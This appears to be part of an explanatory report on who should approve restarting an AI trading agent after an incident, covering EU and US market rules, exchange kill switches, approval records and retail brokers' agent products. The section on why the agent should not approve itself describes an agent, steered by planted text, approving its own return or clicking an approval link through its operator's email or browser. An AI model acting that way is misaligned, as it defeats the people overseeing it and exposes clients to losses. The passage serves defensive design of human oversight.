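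In the EU, a broker that gives clients direct electronic access is responsible for making sure they follow the rules. If the client isn't an investment firm, the broker bears that responsibility alone. A broker in this position would be sensible to ask for evidence of a repair before letting a client's agent trade again.

### What American rules require

The US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which Knight Capital breached, applies to brokers with access to trading on a securities exchange. It covers their clients' orders as well as their own. It doesn't apply to futures.

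*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and to let only people and accounts it has approved in advance use its trading systems. Once a year, the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the broker has reviewed them. The rule doesn't mention restarts, and because the certificate covers the whole system of controls, a chief executive can sign it without knowing that a particular agent stopped and restarted.

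The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) comes closest to a restart rule, though it gives the views of SEC staff and isn't binding. If a client reaches its credit limit and the broker's software blocks further orders, the broker may change the limit if circumstances justify it, but must follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons. The client can't change the limit, so a fund whose agent has reached it can't restore the agent's full authority on its own.

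A temporary increase in a limit can easily become permanent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, therefore expects them to make sure temporary limits return to their old values (*Market Access Rule*).

AI agents are a new focus of the generative AI coverage in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA executive Greg Ruppert repeats some of the report's risks in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and reason in so many steps that the result is hard to trace. Firms are beginning to explore agents that execute trades, he writes. His article creates no new requirements, and Ruppert doesn't say who should approve a restart.

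### How a block comes off

Regulators largely let firms choose the approver, so in practice the design of the blocking software often determines who can restart an agent.

| Block | Who can lift it | Can it end without a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Cboe Futures Exchange kill switch | The exchange's trade desk, at the firm's request | Yes, when the system restarts for the next trading segment |
| CME kill switch, set by the trading firm | Any of the firm's authorized administrators | No |
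| CME kill switch, set by the clearing firm | The clearing firm's administrators | No |
| Trading Technologies, loss or order-count limit | An administrator | No |
| Trading Technologies, market-impact limit | Nobody during the cooling-off period | Yes, when that period ends |

Cboe lets a trading firm or its clearing firm activate the kill switch through a website, but either must contact the exchange's trade desk to reset it. This step slows down someone acting in haste. However, the desk can't know whether the repair works, and nobody has to contact it if the exchange restarts its system first. The firm therefore needs its own block, such as a revoked key, that stays in place until the approver removes it.

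At CME Group, a trading firm's administrator can see a block set by the clearing firm but can't lift it. The clearing firm can't lift the trading firm's block either. CME's staff can act on behalf of either firm, with the same rights as that firm.

CME's protection is weaker within a single trading firm because one administrator can remove a block that another applied. A trader with administrator rights can therefore undo the risk officer's halt. A firm that wants two approvals can ask its clearing firm to add a separate block. The agent then can't trade until both firms have removed their blocks.

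In Trading Technologies' *Restoring trading on an account*, an administrator re-enables an account that has reached its daily order limit by raising the limit until the account is no longer in breach, then clearing the setting that disabled trading. The procedure is similar for an account that has reached its loss limit. Raising the limit makes sense if it was too low for ordinary business. But if an agent has used up 100 orders because it is stuck in a loop, raising the limit to 200 lets it send 100 more.

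The same software's market-impact limit blocks trading after an account has traded too large a share of the volume and the price has moved too far. Administrators set the length of the cooling-off period in advance and can't clear the block by hand before the period ends. This protects them from pressure to restart early, but trading then resumes automatically whether or not anyone has found the cause.

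### One approver or two

A single approver is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible. With two, each may sign assuming the other has checked. Requiring two people also causes more unnecessary delays. If each wrongly refuses a sound agent 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will refuse it 19% of the time.

A second approver is useful mainly because the first may have missed something. But both approvers can miss a fault for the same reason, just as a single cause can make the agent and the risk gate fail together. If both rely on the same engineer's summary and it leaves out the fault, neither can catch it, so the second approval adds little.

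The approvers therefore need separate access to the evidence. One could start from the broker's records and the other from the test results, and each should write down a conclusion before seeing the other's. The approvers' business ties also matter. SEC staff consider the substance of the relationship, not only ownership, when they judge whether a supplier of risk software is independent of a broker's client. A consultant who helped build the agent and hopes for more work on it would fail a similar test for approvers. After its 2012 losses, Knight had to hire an independent consultant for a much wider review of its systems.

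Requiring approval also does little good if someone can change the agent without it. Two Sigma, a New York investment adviser, manages money with quantitative models. Employees had identified weaknesses in some of the models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. During that time, an employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. The SEC (2025) charged the firm with breaching its duty to its clients by failing to reasonably address the weaknesses. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties.

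The Two Sigma case didn't involve a language-model agent or a restart, but the same gap could defeat a reauthorization. If a developer edits the prompt after two people have approved it, the agent will trade on instructions they didn't review. No one should be able to approve their own edits to the live version, and the software should log every edit. Each known weakness also needs a named owner and a deadline, or it may remain for years, as Two Sigma's did.

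The SEC also found that Two Sigma had broken a rule that protects whistleblowers. Whoever approves a restart depends on colleagues being free to report weaknesses, especially when the restart would make money for their managers.

Requiring two approvers is worth the delay when the agent is about to regain authority to open positions with real money. One approver is enough for a move from read-only access to shadow mode, because the agent still can't send orders. A private customer often has no second person to ask.

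### When approval takes too long

A slow, cautious approval process can prolong the damage if a firm needs approval for an urgent repair. Moonwell, a crypto lending service, had this problem in February 2026, though the incident was a pricing fault and didn't involve an AI agent's trading.

Moonwell's borrowers deposit tokens as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too low, other users can repay the loan and take the collateral. Moonwell's governance process approved a change to how it priced one token, cbETH. The new setup used the exchange rate between cbETH and ether, which is slightly above 1, but left out the dollar price of ether. Moonwell therefore valued cbETH at about $1 instead of roughly $2,200, as CoinDesk (2026) reported. Bots seized 1,096 cbETH, leaving Moonwell with nearly $1.8 million in bad debt. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell sets out $2.68M cbETH liquidation compensation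 framework* (2026) reports that borrowers had net losses of about $2.68 million across roughly 181 accounts between 14 and 18 February.

Moonwell quickly cut the limits on deposits and borrowing. It couldn't correct the price until after another vote and a five-day timelock, a compulsory wait before an approved change takes effect. A timelock gives users time to object or withdraw their money, and it prevents someone with a stolen key from changing a price immediately.

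A faster procedure might not have saved much. AzerNEWS's *Crypto exchange suffers loss due to AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 cbETH left within minutes, too fast for almost any approval process. AzerNEWS also attributes Moonwell's pricing to AI algorithms, but CoinDesk describes a misconfiguration. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, an AI tool had helped write the faulty code. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 after mispricing another asset. The February error passed a vote that was meant to check the change, so having many approvers didn't prevent it.

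A trading firm can avoid most of this delay by approving a short list of emergency actions in advance. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, lower its limits or switch it to a tested backup price feed, and a second person can review the decision afterwards. The list shouldn't include raising a limit or restarting the agent. If a position needs urgent attention, a person can trade it while the agent stays off.

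### Automatic restarts after minor faults

Requiring a person to approve every restart would make some agents impractical. If a price feed drops out for 40 seconds at night, the agent's positions might go unmanaged until someone approves the restart in the morning. The delay would add little safety, because a software circuit breaker can handle this kind of failure.

An automatic restart is reasonable if the agent's decisions didn't cause the incident, code can confirm that the cause is gone, and the account still matches the broker's records. Size is a poor test of whether a fault is minor, as it is for mismatches between the account and the broker's records.

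The number of automatic restarts also needs a limit. Suppose a faulty agent can buy $20,000 of shares before a control blocks it, and trading resumes ten minutes later. If the control allows the same amount after each restart, the agent can do this up to 39 times in a trading day of six and a half hours, for a total of $780,000. If the software requires a person to approve any restart after the second block, the total is $40,000 unless that person lets trading resume. Whoever approves the rule for automatic restarts is responsible for every restart it allows, so the records should name that person.

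### Why the agent should not approve itself

The agent should not approve its own return, because the incident casts doubt on the judgment it would use to decide. If hostile text caused the bad trade, the same text could lead the agent to approve its return. The agent also can't answer to a regulator or repay a client.

A second AI agent isn't enough to replace a human approver. If it uses the same model as the trading agent, it may make the same mistake. When Raval and colleagues tested models on explaining another agent's actions, the models often justified actions that were plainly wrong. A second agent can still help by searching logs for things a person should check. The approver then has to look at the original records, because an AI-written summary can leave out the same facts that the trading agent missed.

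The agent must also be technically unable to give the approval. An agent that can read its operator's email or control a browser might be able to click an approval link. The approver should use a separate device and a login that the agent can't access. The agent can still be allowed to request a restart, supply its logs or stop trading, since none of these increases its authority.

### Who approves each step

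The approvals can become stricter as the possible damage grows. The following division would suit a firm with separate trading and risk staff.

| Step | Approval |
|---|---|
| Stopping the agent or lowering a limit | Anyone on duty |
| Resuming after a short data failure | Software, under a rule that risk staff approved in advance |
| Reading only and shadow mode | The strategy owner |
| Proposals and close-only mode | A risk officer |
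| Small live limits | The strategy owner and a risk officer, separately |
| Full authority | The same two people and a senior manager |

Engineers supply the evidence for each step but don't approve their own repair. Compliance staff should have a veto if the incident may have broken a law or an exchange's rules. If the broker, clearing firm or exchange has imposed its own block, it must also agree. In an EU firm, the person chosen under Article 11 must review any material change before it reaches the live system, even if the agent will have very little authority at first.

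Each approver needs the power to refuse. If a risk officer says no and the trader can ask another, someone will eventually say yes. A refusal should therefore stand until there is new evidence or a more senior person overrules it in writing.

### The reauthorization record

The record should show someone who wasn't there what the approvers knew and exactly what they allowed. The example uses the agent that sold 400 shares after reading a false price, with some invented details.

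| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Incident and halt | Sold 400 shares at 10:02 after reading a price of $5 instead of $50; kill switch on at 10:06 |
| Account | Matches the broker's records at 14:00; no working orders or open breaks |
| Cause and certainty | False price and vague instruction; 18 of 20 replays sold, but only 2 of 20 with the correct price |
| Repair | New price tool, clearer selling rule and a 20% price check, each with its author, reviewer and time |
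| Version | Model and settings; digital fingerprints of the code, prompts and startup files |
| Tests | No failures in 149 independent scenarios; ordinary tasks as good as before |
| Known weaknesses | No live test of stock splits; a named engineer to complete one by 30 November |
| Authority returned | Two stocks, $500 an order, 20 orders a day, $2,000 in total |
| Next step | Review after 500 orders and two months; back to shadow mode after any unexplained order |
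| Supervision | The person on duty each hour, and a deputy, both able to stop the agent |
| Approvers | Names, times, what each person checked, and any objections |
| Expiry | After three months, or earlier if the model, prompts or limits change |

Regulators' expectations already cover parts of this record. ESMA states that firms must timestamp, approve and record all material changes. According to Debevoise, FINRA's report suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. Neither provides a template for reauthorizing an agent after an incident.

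The approvers should complete the record before the restart, because people who know a restart went well tend to remember the evidence for it as stronger than it was. The firm should keep refused requests in the same file and store the file where the agent can't edit it.

Software can enforce some entries in the approval record. The risk gate can compare the fingerprints of the running code and prompts with those in the record, and block every order if they differ or the approval has expired. It can't detect when a supplier changes a hosted model but keeps the same name. To look for such changes, the operator can rerun a few of the approved tests every day and withdraw the agent's authority if the results get worse.

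## What changes when a private customer runs the agent?

A private customer who restarts a trading agent usually approves their own repair, because the same person chose the strategy, set up the agent and owns the money. No risk officer can refuse the restart. In 2026 several American brokers began offering agents to private customers, under terms that leave most of the recovery work to the customer.

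### What the brokers offer

Robinhood, a retail broker, supports two kinds of agent. On 27 May 2026 it began letting customers connect an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use other companies' services. In late September it added agents that run inside its own app on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, writes that the in-app agents require no technical skill and that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers were getting access.

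An agent trades in a separate account that the customer funds. In its launch statement for outside agents, Robinhood (2026) promised a notification for every trade, a live activity feed and a button to disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood's in-app agents ask for approval before each trade unless the customer changes the setting, according to the company's *Put institutional power to work*.

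The separate account limits what an outside agent can trade, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can still read the positions, transactions and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

Public launched its agents on 31 March, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June, according to *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) by Finder, a financial comparison site. In August, Finder compared the three companies' disclosures with those of Robinhood and Webull.

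| Product | Controls | What the customer is responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Separate account, notifications, disconnect button | All risk from the agent's trades |
| Public Agents | Customer approves each agent before it starts | Judging whether a strategy is suitable and checking the instructions |
| SoFi Composer | Customer sets rules in advance and can backtest them | The final decision on every trade |
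| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account; limits on capital, assets and trade size | All trading activity |
| Webull MCP Server | No separate account described | Checking orders and watching positions; all losses from the agent's decisions |

All five companies make customers bear their trading losses. Coinbase makes customers responsible for their own trading even in Coinbase Advisor, a separate product that it has registered as an investment adviser with a duty to act in the client's interest.

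The products differ more in how much money a faulty agent can reach. Webull's connects to the customer's main account, so a fault could affect everything in it. A separate account normally limits the loss to the deposit, unless the account can borrow. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees who tested the in-app agent, warns that borrowing can lead to losses larger than the original investment. The terms for customers may differ, but borrowing can increase their losses in the same way.

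### Help after a bad trade

A Robinhood customer can use the broker's records to find out what the agent did and to check the agent's report of its trades. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, every order appears in the agent account's activity list and in the customer's history.

The reasons for a trade are harder to recover. An outside agent's conversations and notes are stored on the customer's computer or by the AI supplier, so the customer has to save them before starting a new session.

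Robinhood says its support staff can help diagnose a trade that looks wrong by reviewing what the customer asked the agent to do and what it did. This is the only such review in Finder's comparison. The company offers it to help resolve disputes and doesn't promise to repay losses. Robinhood also says it doesn't monitor or audit outside agents, so customers have to spot most bad trades themselves.

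A support worker who only compares the instruction with the trade will miss some faults. In the earlier example, the agent sold 400 shares because of a false price, and a support worker could reasonably have concluded that the agent had followed its instructions.

Disconnecting the agent may also leave its orders in the market. Under the employee agreement, disabling the in-app agent prevents new orders but doesn't cancel those it has already submitted. Unless the broker says otherwise, a customer should assume that any disconnect button works this way and cancel the orders by hand. The same agreement lets testers view or correct the agent's memory by asking the agent, so after an incident they would be relying on the agent to report its memory accurately.

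A customer could stop an agent after a bad trade and have the same agent trading again within minutes. For connection problems, Robinhood advises customers to disconnect the agent and connect it again, and its overview describes no check on whether anyone has repaired the agent. None of the controls Finder lists for the five companies checks for this either.

### Why investor protection insurance doesn't pay

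In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects brokerage customers when a broker fails and their assets are missing. According to Finder, it covers up to $500,000 per customer, of which at most $250,000 can be for cash. SIPC doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or claims about bad advice.

Suppose an agent spends $10,000 on shares the customer didn't want, and they fall to $6,000. The customer has lost $4,000, but the shares are still in the account, so nothing is missing. If the broker then failed and the shares disappeared, SIPC would try to restore the shares, not the $4,000. This would be true whether the agent had misread an instruction or obeyed a planted message. Some assets have no SIPC protection, including cryptocurrency that customers hold through Robinhood.

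### Timed locks

Some brokers let customers lock themselves out of trading for a fixed time. At Zerodha, an Indian broker, a customer who disables a segment (one part of the market) can't reactivate it for 12 hours. After that, the customer can reactivate it with a one-time code sent by email or text message and trade immediately. Zerodha's *What is Kill Switch?* presents the lock as protection against burnout from excessive trading.

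A person who is angry about a loss may calm down during the 12-hour lock, but the wait won't fix a faulty price tool. If a customer locks a segment at 2 p.m., the lock ends at 2 a.m., before the next session opens, so the agent misses only the rest of that afternoon's trading.

The locks also work poorly as emergency stops. Zerodha tells customers to make sure they have no open orders or positions before they disable a segment, and the change can take five minutes. Upstox, another Indian broker, cancels open orders automatically but also requires the customer to close all positions in the segment first, according to its *Launch of Kill Switch API* (2026). Someone whose agent has just bought the wrong shares would have to sell them before locking the segment. It is better to cut off the agent first and then decide what to do with the shares.

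Upstox's lock has another weakness when the trader is a program. Customers can both disable and enable a segment through software. If the agent's key works for this function, the agent may be able to unlock the segment itself after the 12 hours. Zerodha's one-time code is a better barrier, unless the agent can read the customer's email.

A timed lock still helps someone who works alone, because it prevents a restart in the first hour, when the wish to win back a loss may be strongest. The customer has to use that time to find the fault.

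### One person in every role

*AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer, built a trading agent on Claude. He spent two and a half weeks teaching it his approach to risk, then gave it $100,000 of simulated money. It kept choosing large, steady companies, and he repeatedly overrode it in favour of riskier trades. Over 30 days the portfolio gained about 7%, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500, but at its lowest it was down 22%.

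Nesler wrote the rules, changed them, set the acceptable risk and judged the results. In a firm, a risk officer might have asked why he kept overruling the agent's caution. Nesler doesn't recommend giving the agent real money.

He also gave the agent about $30 of real money on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. It did badly on sports but won about 60% of its trades on the price of Bitcoin, and it eventually lost all the money. An agent that wins 60% of its trades still loses money if its average loss is more than one and a half times its average gain. An owner who judges the agent by how many trades it wins can therefore easily restart one that loses money.

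Unlike a firm's trader, a private owner bears the whole loss and so has a stronger financial reason to be careful. But the owner also wrote the repair and wants it to work, which makes their estimate of whether the fault will recur less reliable.

### A recovery procedure for one person

A firm's full procedure is too much for someone whose agent trades a $2,000 account. A shorter version can keep the most important checks.

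1. Disconnect the agent and pause any scheduled tasks. Then open the broker's own app and cancel the working orders.

2. Save the agent's conversations, notes and settings. Compare its list of trades with the broker's statement, and explain every difference in shares or open orders.

3. Replace every key and password the agent could have read, and remove its permission at the broker and at the AI supplier. This is worth doing even if the agent could trade in only one account, because it may have been able to read the others.

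4. Move most of the money out. The agent's account should hold only what the owner can afford to lose and should have no ability to borrow. If the broker offers no separate account, the owner can open one elsewhere. Refilling the account defeats the limit, since a $500 account that the owner refills three times has put $2,000 at risk.

5. Test the repair without letting the agent trade. With an in-app agent, the owner can leave approvals on and decline every order for a week. An outside agent connected to Robinhood has one tool that simulates an order and another that places it. If the AI platform allows it, the owner can switch off the second.

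6. Ask someone else to look before the agent regains any authority.

The other person needs the broker's statement, a written explanation of the fault and three questions to ask: which order was wrong, what has changed since, and how does the owner know that the change works? They don't need to be a programmer or have access to the account. If the owner's only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong for a few days, the agent should stay off. Another chatbot is a poor substitute for this person because the owner can keep rephrasing the question until it agrees.

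The owner should write the conditions for a restart before the first incident, and send them to the person who will check them. For example:

- If the account falls 20% from its peak, or the agent places an order I can't explain, it stops for at least two trading days.
- It returns with approvals on and half its previous money.
- I turn approvals off only after 50 proposals that break no rule.
- After a second unexplained order, I close the account.

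The 20% rule would have stopped Nesler's agent during its profitable month. Because of this drawback, the owner has to choose the limit early. Someone who is already down 20% can easily decide that it should have been 25%.

Most private customers can also choose never to restart the agent. If it wasn't managing a hedge or a stop-loss, they lose only the trades it might have made. Keeping approvals on permanently is also a good choice if the agent sends only a few orders a day.

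### Should the broker have to check?

Brokers have reasonable arguments for leaving the restart to the customer. The customer chose the agent, wrote its instructions and decided how much money to give it. A broker can't inspect an outside agent's prompts or memory, so it has little basis for judging a repair. A customer might also take the broker's approval as a guarantee. Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't consider hosting an agent to be financial advice and compares acting on the agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. Robinhood executives have said the existing safeguards are enough to deal with agents going rogue, according to CNA's *Robinhood opens platform to AI agents for trading, credit card purchases*.

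The comparison with a friend is weak because a friend doesn't place the order. It is even weaker for the in-app agents, because under the employee agreement Robinhood supplies the agent's connection to the account, its tools and its interface. Only the language model comes from outside. If one of those tools returns a wrong price, the customer can't find or fix the fault.

Brokers also gain from a quick restart, because a stopped agent sends them no orders. The Information reports that customers' trading brought in most of Robinhood's revenue in the first quarter, and that trading firms and exchanges pay it for stock and option orders. This incentive is a reason not to leave the design of reconnection entirely to brokers, though it doesn't show that Robinhood made reconnection easy because of it.

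American law doesn't clearly settle who is responsible when an agent causes harm. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, argues that a broker's disclaimers don't determine whether an agent gives investment advice or, if it does, who counts as the adviser. The lawyers expect the developer, the platform and the customer to dispute responsibility. The market access rule doesn't mention restarts.

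Seven House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions on 23 June 2026. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, and what liability the agent's developer bears. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding and order size, approval procedures, transaction logs or a dispute process. None of the questions is about restarting an agent after an incident. The members requested answers by 31 July, but in late August Finder knew of no public response.

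Statements by FINRA and SEC officials in October 2026 added pressure on firms but set no rule for restarting an agent. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said on 15 October that AI doesn't change firms' duty to supervise, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. A few days later, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reported that the head of the SEC's investment management division had warned that guidance could come "too late".

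The UK's FCA comes closer to addressing the customer's problem. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA expects firms to work out how to recognize a customer's agent, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get support if something goes wrong. It lets firms decide what form that support takes.

Some large firms are controlling access more tightly. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reports that the broker Charles Schwab is blocking unauthorized agents that log in as customers. Schwab plans to offer a controlled connection through which an agent could read balances but not move money. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that customers who give outside agents access to their accounts should understand that there is a "liability transfer". Schwab's policy shows that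 a broker can set conditions for an agent's access without knowing how the agent works.

A broker could do the same for restarts. After a customer reports a wrong trade or the agent hits a loss limit, the broker could show the customer all open orders and positions and ask the customer to confirm that they are correct. It could then reconnect the agent with approvals on and a lower spending limit. For an in-app agent, the broker should also test its own tools before reconnecting the agent. The customer would still be responsible for the strategy and could sell by hand at any time.

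The check shouldn't apply to every dropped connection, or customers would soon click through it without reading.
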